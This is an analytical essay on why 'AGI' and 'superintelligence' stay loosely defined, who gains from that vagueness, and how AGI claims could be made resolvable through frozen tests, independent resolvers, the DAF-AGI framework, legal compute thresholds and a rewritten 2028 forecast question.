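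"Superintelligence" is the most prominent replacement. Meta uses "personal superintelligence" for AI that would help each person pursue their own goals, and Microsoft uses "humanist superintelligence" for AI that would always work in people's service. Both phrases describe the AI's purpose, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts. A system could serve the purposes Meta and Microsoft describe without being nearly that capable, and the reverse is also possible.

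Switching to a different word can also change a forecast more than drift in the meaning of a single word. Suppose everyone in the earlier example switches from talking about AGI to talking about superintelligence, by which they mean definition C. The forecaster's headline number falls from 0.61 to 0.05, again with no change in her beliefs about AI. Her old forecast stays open because nobody is asking any more whether AI has met A or B, even though it may have.

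Governments began to adopt the term "superintelligence" in 2026. They can use it loosely in a statement of intent to indicate the subject, as companies do. But a law that imposed duties on whoever built a superintelligence would need to set out a threshold, a test and an authority to apply the test, because the term doesn't specify them.

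## Who gains and who loses when AGI stays loosely defined

If a law imposed duties on AGI developers without setting a threshold, somebody would later have to decide which companies it covered. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition also determines when a company can say AGI has arrived. The timing can raise a company's valuation, trigger or delay regulation, and change what governments fund. Without an agreed definition, some groups can use the term however suits them, usually at someone else's expense.

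### Developers

A developer can raise money for a goal it has not defined precisely. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering, though Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) quotes its warning that a listing "may be a while". Around the same time, Altman published a statement of goals that included giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", Fortune (2026) reports. Investors can't tell from that phrase what kind of system to expect. Fortune describes AGI as AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, and by that standard anyone with a chatbot arguably has one already. By the standard in OpenAI's charter, Altman was proposing about eight billion highly autonomous systems, each better than people at most paid work.

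Other companies' fundraising better shows what investors will pay for. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, told prospective shareholders that AI was a $26.5 trillion opportunity, or 93% of the total market for its businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). That is nearly as much as the US economy produces in a year. PitchBook (2026) lists Safe Superintelligence, a startup that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion with no revenue. Anthropic published its share-offering papers on 26 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads them as a plan built on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself. Anthropic also warns in the papers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

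Investors are willing to back distant goals, but these examples don't show that vagueness raises the price they pay. Safe Superintelligence's investors may simply trust Sutskever. A market estimate or a phrase such as "closing the loop" can also attract money without the word "AGI".

US law gives companies a further reason to stay vague. Courts generally treat loose optimism as "puffery", which investors can't sue over, while a specific false statement can be fraud. Shareholders would have a much weaker case against a company that said "Welcome to the AGI era" than against one that wrongly said its model outperformed 90% of accountants.

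A loose definition also lets a company give different answers to different people. If AI met an easy definition of AGI but not a demanding one, the company could tell customers that AGI had arrived. At the same time, it could put off anything it had promised others once AGI arrived by telling them that it hadn't arrived yet.

A loose definition makes promises easy to postpone. Fletcher and Khan call companies' definitions "political instruments" and note that the wording affects which problems a company can defer. OpenAI, for instance, promised to stop competing with a rival that came close to AGI, but it can avoid doing so as long as it decides what counts as "close". In autumn 2025 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal that sounded firmer: a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. But according to The Decoder, they said they would "define what that means"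 at that point, which would make the deadline hard to miss.

Siegler names two downsides of using "AGI" for marketing, although he first says the downside is "Absolutely nothing!" Announcing AGI when most people's lives haven't changed feeds the public backlash against AI, and it draws attention away from the actual progress. OpenAI's competitors also suffer from a backlash, so neither harm falls on OpenAI alone, and one company may have too little reason to hold back.

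### Suppliers and investors

Nvidia's Jensen Huang credited his company's hardware when he announced that AGI had arrived. A supplier benefits from such a claim if it persuades customers to buy more chips, and it takes on no obligation by making it. The benefit to Nvidia is harder to measure because Huang posted the claim three days after OpenAI released Astra, and any rise in Nvidia's share price that week could have been a response to the model.

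Investors' interests depend on what they hold. Existing shareholders gain if a claim that AGI has arrived raises the price at which they can sell, but their buyers pay more for the same company. Microsoft stood to lose from such a claim while its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on AGI, and Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones during that period. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a threshold in a contract may reward delay or gradual changes to the definition. This contract gave Microsoft a reason to prefer delay, but OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict.

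### Sceptics, forecasters and campaigners

No list of human abilities is complete, so a sceptic can always name one that machines lack. This makes the sceptic's position easy to defend, but a sceptic who never says what would change their mind gives others an excuse to ignore a good objection. Gary Marcus avoided this problem in his 2024 bet by naming ten tasks in advance.

Forecasters can use a loose definition of AGI to avoid a bad score. Suppose one gives "AGI by 2030" a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and by 2030 AI meets an easy definition but not a demanding one. The first says she meant the easy definition, and claims a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The second says he meant the demanding one, and claims (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01. Both forecasts look almost perfect, but if they were scored under the same definition, one of them would have an error of 0.81.

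Campaigners benefit too. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, observes that interested parties project utopian or dystopian features onto AGI to support "their calls for more power and resources". This applies both to groups that raise money by warning about AGI and to companies that raise it by promising AGI. The evidence for these benefits is mainly that a loosely defined term makes them possible. Nobody seems to have measured how often sceptics, forecasters or campaigners change definitions to protect themselves.

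### Regulators, the public and people with rights

The UN's AI Advisory Body, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, warned that confusion between hype and reality can favour major AI companies over policymakers, civil society and the public. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one way this happens "conceptual arbitrage". When people understand a goal differently, a system's builders decide in practice which version it serves, and outsiders may assume it has met another. A hospital manager who hears that AGI has arrived might take this to mean that the system is "highly autonomous" and let it work unsupervised, when the speaker meant only that it did well on a wide range of tests.

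A regulator can benefit from a broad term because it can apply an old rule to a new kind of system without waiting for new legislation. But each company it tries to regulate can argue that the term doesn't cover its product, and the company usually knows more about the product than the regulator does.

The loss is easiest to calculate for someone with a right that depends on AGI. Suppose a contract pays $10 billion if AGI exists by 2030, and the chance of that is 50%. If everyone could recognise AGI, the right would be worth 0.5 × $10 billion = $5 billion. If a judge would accept the evidence only 40% of the time when AGI does exist, the right is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 billion = $2 billion, before legal fees. A vague condition can therefore shift value, in this case $3 billion, to the party that would have had to pay, even if neither party intended it to.

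### Ambiguity without deceit

People also leave goals vague for honest reasons. Eisenberg (1984), in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication*, objected to the standard advice that organisations should always be as clear as possible. In a passage quoted in *Clarity and ambiguity*, Eisenberg wrote that people in organisations have "multiple, often conflicting goals" and try to satisfy several of them rather than maximise one. Eisenberg called their deliberate use of unclear language strategic ambiguity and described three effects.

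First, a loose definition allows "unified diversity", meaning that people with different goals can work on the same project. A researcher who wants to understand intelligence and an engineer who wants to automate office work can both join a company that is building AGI. If the company made them agree on which tasks an AGI must do and how well, they might find that they wanted different things. The researchers who founded the AGI field had no agreed definition either.

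Ambiguity also makes it easier for institutions to change. OpenAI went from a nonprofit laboratory to a company with shareholders while keeping the same mission, and "AGI" was loose enough to suit both. *They are always ambiguous when they don't know* (2023) adds that vague statements are easier to deny later, but its title suggests an innocent explanation, that people are vague when they don't know how things will turn out.

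Eisenberg's third effect is that ambiguity strengthens the opinions people already have of a speaker, and so protects those in privileged positions. Brockman's phrase "the AGI era" could sound like a considered judgement to people who trusted him and like advertising to people who didn't, and it gave neither group a reason to change their opinion of him.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether such ambiguity is healthy. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast Eisenberg's view of ambiguity as a possible resource with a 2003 complaint that it is an "ugly" feature of organisations, because nobody can fix a problem without knowing what it is. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises Annette Markham's 1996 case study of a small design company. She questioned whether a vague message invites many viewpoints when the boss sends it, since staff may not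 feel free to express their own. The same doubt applies to AGI, because thousands of people may have their own idea of OpenAI's goal but only its leaders can act on theirs.

One can say that "AGI" works like a strategically ambiguous term without accusing anyone of planning it. *Cleaning Out My Journals* (2016) contains notes on Ryan Clark's study of how the physicist Niels Bohr answered Einstein's criticism of quantum mechanics. Clark argued that a reader can identify the features of a text that invite several readings without taking a position on whether its author intended them.

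### The case against AGI as the field's guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the harm goes beyond the losses of particular groups. They argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal, because it worsens six problems, or "traps", that make it hard to choose good goals:

- Illusion of consensus: a shared word hides disagreement about what people are trying to build.
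- Bad science: if nobody has defined the thing an experiment is about, almost any result can seem to support the claim.
- Presumed neutrality: people present a choice that involves political and ethical values as purely technical.
- Goal lottery: a goal wins because of money, luck or circumstance, without enough scientific or social merit. One example is the pursuit of top benchmark scores.
- Generality debt: researchers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone.
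- Exclusion: the people whom AI affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in the goals.

They recommend more specific goals, more of them, and a wider range of people choosing them. Making goals more specific would do the most to make claims about AI checkable. For example, a hospital could tell whether it had met the goal "halve the time radiologists spend on routine scans without missing more tumours".

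The evidence that these traps exist is stronger than the evidence that AGI contributes to them. The paper acknowledges that benchmark chasing and exclusion also occur in research unrelated to AGI, and it relies mostly on examples and citations to argue that AGI makes them worse. Comparing papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't would be a stronger test.

The paper considers the reply that researchers should improve the definition and keep the goal. Google DeepMind's levels, for example, arguably reduce the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements that people usually treat as one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out that this could work. But they answer that people want AGI as a goal mainly because it promises the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the word has so much cultural weight that even careful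 definitions will feed the hype. This second point is persuasive, because Hendrycks and colleagues published a detailed definition in 2025, and a year later Brockman and Huang announced AGI without using that definition or any other.

Another reply is that AGI can be one goal among many. In the 2000s its supporters were a minority who thought mainstream AI research had become too narrow, so they added to the variety that the paper defends. Most of the critique still applies, because it is directed at treating AGI as *the* goal and giving it most of the computing power.

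The paper's suggested replacement is weaker. If the field must have a single overarching aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "the support and benefit of human beings". This leaves even more undefined than AGI does, including which people should benefit and who decides what benefits them. They can reply that established methods can show whether a tool meets its users' needs, and that they would prefer no overarching aim at all. But they don't discuss a drawback of renouncing the term, which is that companies would keep using it while fewer independent researchers worked on a definition for checking the companies' claims.

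### Is the vagueness deliberate?

A company that benefits from a vague word may still be honestly unsure what it means. Aguilera Briones writes that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it, but the author is no longer independent. To infer that the vagueness is deliberate, we need signs that are more likely if it is a strategy than if the company is honestly unsure. The table shows how four such signs apply to OpenAI.

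| Sign of a strategy | OpenAI's record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning moves just when an obligation changes | The charter's text stayed the same, but an arrival claim came 129 days after AGI disappeared from the published payment terms | weak support |
| Different audiences get different definitions | The public had the charter, while a private agreement reportedly added a $100 billion condition | some support |
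| The company withholds evidence that could settle the claim | No GDPval score in Astra's launch materials | weak support |
| Every shift favours the company | Altman disparaged the term while a declaration of AGI could still have helped OpenAI | evidence against |

OpenAI's amended contract with Microsoft stopped tying payments to technological progress on 27 April 2026, 129 days before Brockman's remarks on 3 September. Tech Trenches, a newsletter that sets the dates side by side, calls them "a sequence, not a motive". That caution is justified. Under the old terms, AGI would mainly have cost Microsoft, and OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue once the expert panel agreed. A company that cared only about the money therefore had more reason to claim AGI in March than in September, so the incentives don't support the obvious accusation that OpenAI waited to announce AGI until it no longer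 cost the company anything.

A better version of the accusation is that the old contract terms made it risky to claim AGI casually. If Brockman had said "we're there" in March, he might have started a dispute with Microsoft that OpenAI wasn't ready for. He would also have helped Musk, who until the jury's verdict on 18 May was asking a court to rule that OpenAI's models were AGI. By September both risks had largely gone. Brockman mentioned the first himself when he told reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

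But the model had changed as well. Someone who sincerely thought AGI was close could have decided that Astra was it, and companies tend to save their boldest statements for a launch. Suppose a reader starts out undecided and thinks an arrival claim within those 129 days was 60% likely if OpenAI was being strategic and 40% likely if it wasn't. The probability of strategy should then rise from 50% to

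(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

which is far short of proof.

OpenAI's plans to sell shares don't strengthen the case much. According to PitchBook, Altman had wanted a listing as early as September 2026 at a target of $1 trillion, which would have coincided with Brockman's claim. But the finance chief preferred 2027, and OpenAI backed away from the earlier date in June. Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) describes the company as racing to raise funds after the delay. A company in that position would have a motive for bold claims in almost any month, so the motive does little to explain why this one came in September.

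If the reports are right, the private $100 billion condition suggests that OpenAI could agree to something closer to a measurable test when a partner with money at stake wanted one, and that its public definition wasn't vague simply because it had failed to think of numbers. But Microsoft may have wanted the condition for its own protection, as an addition to the public definition.

The missing GDPval score also has an innocent explanation. Tech Trenches reports that neither the announcement nor the system card (OpenAI's technical account of the model) included a result from GDPval, the company's own test of paid work. But OpenAI didn't call Astra AGI in those materials, so it had no AGI claim to support there. It had also published the first GDPval results in 2025 even though a competitor's model came top.

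The unclear wording also weakened OpenAI's own position, which is evidence against the charge. OpenAI had the right to end its payments when AGI arrived, but a right that is hard to prove is worth less, like the $5 billion claim that shrank to $2 billion. In April 2026 OpenAI gave up the right in exchange for other terms. With a clear definition and a strong model, it could presumably have asked for more. The wording also let Musk argue in court that GPT-4 was AGI.

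Some executives have tried to drop the term "AGI". Altman disparaged it in August 2025, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers "powerful AI". This suggests that they don't value its vagueness, though dropping the term can also help a company escape promises that depend on it. Brockman has acknowledged the vagueness openly, which people who use vagueness to deceive don't usually do. Siegler reports that he told reporters in September that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing".

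The evidence fits opportunism better than a plan to keep "AGI" vague. The term had several meanings before OpenAI existed, so nobody there had to make it vague. OpenAI and Microsoft had a good chance to clarify it in October 2025, when they created an expert panel, but they published neither its members nor its criteria. They may have wanted to keep their contract private without intending to mislead anyone. Internal messages about keeping the term open would be far better evidence of intent than any sequence of dates.

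### The best defence of vagueness

If researchers had defined AGI in the 1960s as a machine that could beat the world chess champion, they would have had to declare success when Deep Blue won in 1997. They chose chess as a research problem because it seemed to require general intelligence, and they only learned that it didn't by solving it. A precise definition written too early can lock in this kind of mistake, particularly if laws and contracts depend on it.

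A precise definition also gives developers something to train for. Suppose AGI means scoring 30 points on a certain test. A month of general research raises both a system's ability and its score by one point, while a month of practice on similar questions raises only the score, by three points. A developer can reach 30 points in 30 months of research or 10 months of practice, and one that is in a race will choose practice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that even the ARC tests, which are meant to measure learning instead of practised skill, do enough good to outweigh the score-chasing they encourage.

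Disagreement over a definition can be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the argument that privacy is an essentially contested concept, and that this helps it adapt as technology changes. A definition of privacy written when people sent sealed letters would not have covered location data from phones. Similarly, people who disagree about AGI may notice abilities that a fixed list would leave out. Long-term memory hardly featured in older tests, such as the Turing test, but now looks like one of the main abilities AI systems lack.

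How well this defence works depends on what the text is for. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) studied a cooperative whose bylaws and job descriptions were both vague. The vague bylaws helped, because members could reinterpret the organisation's goals and make the changes needed to become solvent. But the vague job descriptions made key positions unworkable and led to a crisis. OpenAI's mission is like the bylaws, and some looseness there has probably done more good than harm. Its promise to stop competing and its old terms with Microsoft are more like the job descriptions, since somebody had to act on them.

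If AGI is still too poorly understood to define, then nobody understands it well enough to know that they have built it. Anyone who defends a loose definition on those grounds can't consistently announce that AGI has arrived.

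## Ways to make AGI claims resolvable

People can write a usable definition of AGI without knowing what general intelligence really is. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method for this called explication, which replaces a loose concept with a sharper one that suits a stated purpose. People once counted whales as fish, for example, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that was more useful for classifying animals. Carnap judged a replacement by whether it resembled the old concept and was exact, fruitful and simple, not by whether it was true.

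The best replacement for "AGI" therefore depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four purposes: sharing a vocabulary, forecasting, triggering protective action early, and giving a verdict. Suppose a government would lose $100 billion if AGI arrived and it wasn't ready, and could prevent the whole loss by spending $5 billion. It should spend the money once the chance of AGI exceeds 5%. A court deciding whether a contract requires a payment would normally want a chance above 50%. A 20% chance would be enough for the government but not for the court, so an early-warning definition should be easier to meet than a contractual one.

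### Five remedies

The easiest remedy is to freeze a dated version of the definition, so that any change applies only to later claims. ARC Prize numbers its tests, and Aguilera Briones notes that it replaced the first version with the second openly and without altering earlier results. But the second version was much harder, so nobody can compare scores across the two. An institution that freezes its definition therefore has to either keep using an ageing test or replace it and lose the ability to track progress from one version to the next.

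Even when a definition of AGI is fixed in advance, someone with no stake in the result has to judge whether it has been met. The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025 was a partial example. US legislators have proposed something similar for safety, with a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Independent judges cost money and need access to unreleased models, and many of the people qualified for the job have worked for AI companies or own shares in them.

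Automating the resolver wouldn't fully solve this if Majumdar is right that no program, including the AI itself, can judge every case correctly. A human panel can at least avoid false approvals if it certifies only clear cases and answers "not shown" to the rest. That caution disadvantages whoever would have gained from a yes.

A judge can also report a separate verdict under each of several definitions. AGI Society did something close to this when it compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests. Someone worried about jobs and someone interested in learning can each look at the results that matter to them. But a contract needs a single answer, and a company can advertise the tests its model passed and leave out the rest. If a model has a 20% chance of meeting each of 12 independent definitions, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of meeting at least one. Real definitions overlap, so the true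 figure would be lower, but the judge should still fix the list beforehand and publish the failures.

Narrower milestones avoid the need to define general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plan that assumes AGI is far off. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "automated coder" for AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI developer. These milestones are easier to check than AGI, but they can still be ambiguous. For example, "half of AI research" could mean half of the hours, the experiments or the money.

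The length of task an AI can complete is another possible milestone. METR measures it by the time a skilled person would need. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the person's time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks. "It can do two days' work" and "it can do half a day's work" could therefore describe the same model, so the milestone has to specify a success rate. It also has to specify the kind of task, because a model might manage long programming projects and little else.

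The last remedy is to drop the word. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced AGI with dates and a cap in their published payment terms. This works well when people only need to know when an obligation ends, but it doesn't settle whether AGI has arrived or stop other people from announcing that it has.

### A framework for choosing a definition

Freezing a definition or reporting under several requires somebody to choose which ones to use. Aguilera Briones designed the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) to help with that choice. It assesses definitions, not AI systems, by how well they would let independent judges reach a verdict. Each definition gets a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria:

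- Test: it provides a procedure whose result competent people would agree on.
- Generality: it requires breadth, either across areas fixed in advance or on tasks the system did not prepare for.
- Autonomy: it makes clear whether the system must act on its own. "No" is as good an answer as "yes".
- Comparison: it specifies which people, or what other standard, the system has to match.
- Stability: the same rule gives comparable results over time.

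There is no total score, because a good test can't make up for a missing comparison group.

Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to a claim he composed from arguments common between 2023 and 2025. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The table shows his marks and the verdict under each family of definitions.

| Family and example | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Has AGI arrived? |
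|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (his composite of common wordings) | partial | low | low | low | low | yes, if people accept the tasks as broad enough |
| Economic effect (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undetermined |
| Levels (Google DeepMind) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | no |
| Human ability tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
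| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |

He also considered the view that no single definition is possible or desirable, which gives no verdict.

The claim passed only under the family of definitions with the lowest marks. It could still be true, since a definition that is hard to apply could describe intelligence well. But anyone making the claim has to defend the choice of definition as well as the evidence about AI. No family got a high mark for stability, which makes claims harder to settle years after they are made.

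Some of the marks are debatable. Under the framework's rules, a definition should get only "partial" for its test if it leaves out a detail that could change the verdict. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't specify how far a score may drop when testers rephrase the questions, so its mark of "high" seems generous.

Nobody has tested whether other people would give the same marks as Aguilera Briones, who also chose the cases. A second person could easily test this by scoring the same 25 cells. If the second person used each of the three marks as often as he did, the two would agree on about 40% of the cells by chance. If they actually agreed on 18 cells, or 72%, Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, would be (0.72 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.53, which is only moderate.

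The verdicts are also based on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 are a reason to reconsider the "no" for learning efficiency. The marks for the definitions should stay valid longer, because they depend on the wording, not on what the latest model can do.

### Who controls the definition

DAF-AGI also includes an unscored audit of who wrote a definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system meets it, who stands to profit from the verdict, and which outsiders can verify or appeal that verdict. People should know these things before they adopt a definition as a public standard.

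In his audit of OpenAI's charter, Aguilera Briones finds that OpenAI wrote the definition and could gain from either verdict. Nobody has the job of certifying AGI, outsiders have no way to appeal, and OpenAI controls revisions and has disclosed no procedure for them. For the score by Hendrycks and colleagues, he finds no documented financial interest in the verdict, but the same people wrote the definition and did the scoring. He also applies the audit to himself and discloses that his research programme would benefit if governments adopted his ideas.

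The audit is probably the more useful half of the framework, because two people can check most of its answers against public documents. It is intended mainly for governments that rely on other people's definitions. Aguilera Briones cites an index showing that 19 Latin American countries receive about 1.12% of global AI investment but account for 6.6% of world output. Such countries seldom write the tests that everyone else uses. He argues that they can still develop the ability to dispute an imported definition, check systems against it themselves, and refuse later changes. That takes skilled analysts, who cost much less than a large computing industry.

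### What laws measure instead

Legislators have mostly avoided defining AGI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds.

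Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the other two. Developers can calculate this number from their own records before training starts, and accountants can check revenue.

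Neither compute threshold measures what a model can do. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After about three years and four months, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations and stay far below California's threshold. The EU partly addresses this problem. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose that risk. These decisions bring back some judgment, but the law specifies who makes them.

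At least one US federal bill, the Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI. It proposed an AGI steering committee for the Defense Department and described AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". This wording doesn't specify which humans or what share of tasks, and "potential" might even include a model still in training.

Congress created a similar committee in December 2025 but did not define AGI (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The omission does little harm because the committee only has to develop policy and report by 31 January 2027, and no company gains or loses a right under this section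 when AGI arrives.

A recent federal order shows that a new term achieves little by itself. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order applies to federal agencies' own documents and, for now, gives the new term the old one's legal meaning. That meaning covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, so a program that recommends films would count as super intelligence.

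In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at everything, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* The order's definition is fairly exact, but it fails Carnap's requirement that a new concept resemble the one people already use. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact.

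Under another US order, from June 2026, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which systems count as frontier models, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The order names a resolver, and secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But outsiders can't check the agency's decisions or find out whether it has changed the test.

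### Rewriting "we will have AGI by 2028"

Anyone who claims "we will have AGI by 2028" first has to choose one definition of AGI to make the claim resolvable. The version below defines AGI as AI that can do most remote freelance work as well as professionals. It uses the Remote Labor Index, on which the best system scored 15.8% in July 2026.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will one AI system complete at least 80% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by 31 December 2028? |
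| Test | The 240 projects as they stood on 1 October 2026. The system gets the original brief and files but no human help, and may cost at most $633 per project on average, which is what the freelancers charged. Unreleased systems count if the resolver can test them. |
| Reference group | The freelancers who did the original projects. Three human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it is at least as good. |
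| Resolver | Three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third. None may work for an AI company or own shares in one. |
| Fallback | If the organisers withdraw the test or the projects leak, the arbitrators buy 100 new projects of the same kinds from freelancers and apply the same rules. |
| No test by the deadline | The question is void, and nobody wins or loses. |

The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but both sides know it in advance. The projects in the fallback would cost about $63,300, plus fees for the evaluators and arbitrators. Luck would also matter more, because 100 projects are a small sample. A system that could complete 77% of all such projects would have a better than one in four chance of reaching 80% on the sample.

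Voiding the question when a test is missing avoids an undeserved "no", but a developer that expected its system to fail could then escape a "no" by refusing to let the arbitrators test it.

### How the rewritten question could still fail

The question stays open for 27 months, which is longer than many leading benchmarks last. A developer could buy thousands of similar freelance projects, train a model on them, and pass in 2027 with a system that is poor at other work. The question would resolve "yes", but critics could fairly object that the system wasn't AGI even in the limited sense the question used.

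Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, or hidden questions under strict access controls. New questions would make it harder to train for the test, but adding them means the test can't be frozen. One compromise is to freeze the method for choosing projects and buy new ones just before the deadline. By then many freelancers may use AI, so the new projects could set a higher standard than the old ones. Keeping the old projects could make the standard too low, because clients in 2028 may no longer accept work that satisfied them in 2025.

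The question could also produce a misleading "no". A system might run a large company well but be bad at editing audio and building 3D models, and so complete only 75% of the projects. Many people would call that system AGI, but a forecaster who predicted "yes" would still lose.

Better wording can't prevent all such cases, because nobody knows in advance which abilities will turn out to be easy for machines. The two sides can prepare for this by asking the arbitrators to say, along with their verdict, whether the result still reflects the question's original meaning. If it doesn't, the verdict and the forecasters' scores should stand, but anyone who still wants to know about AGI has to write a new question.
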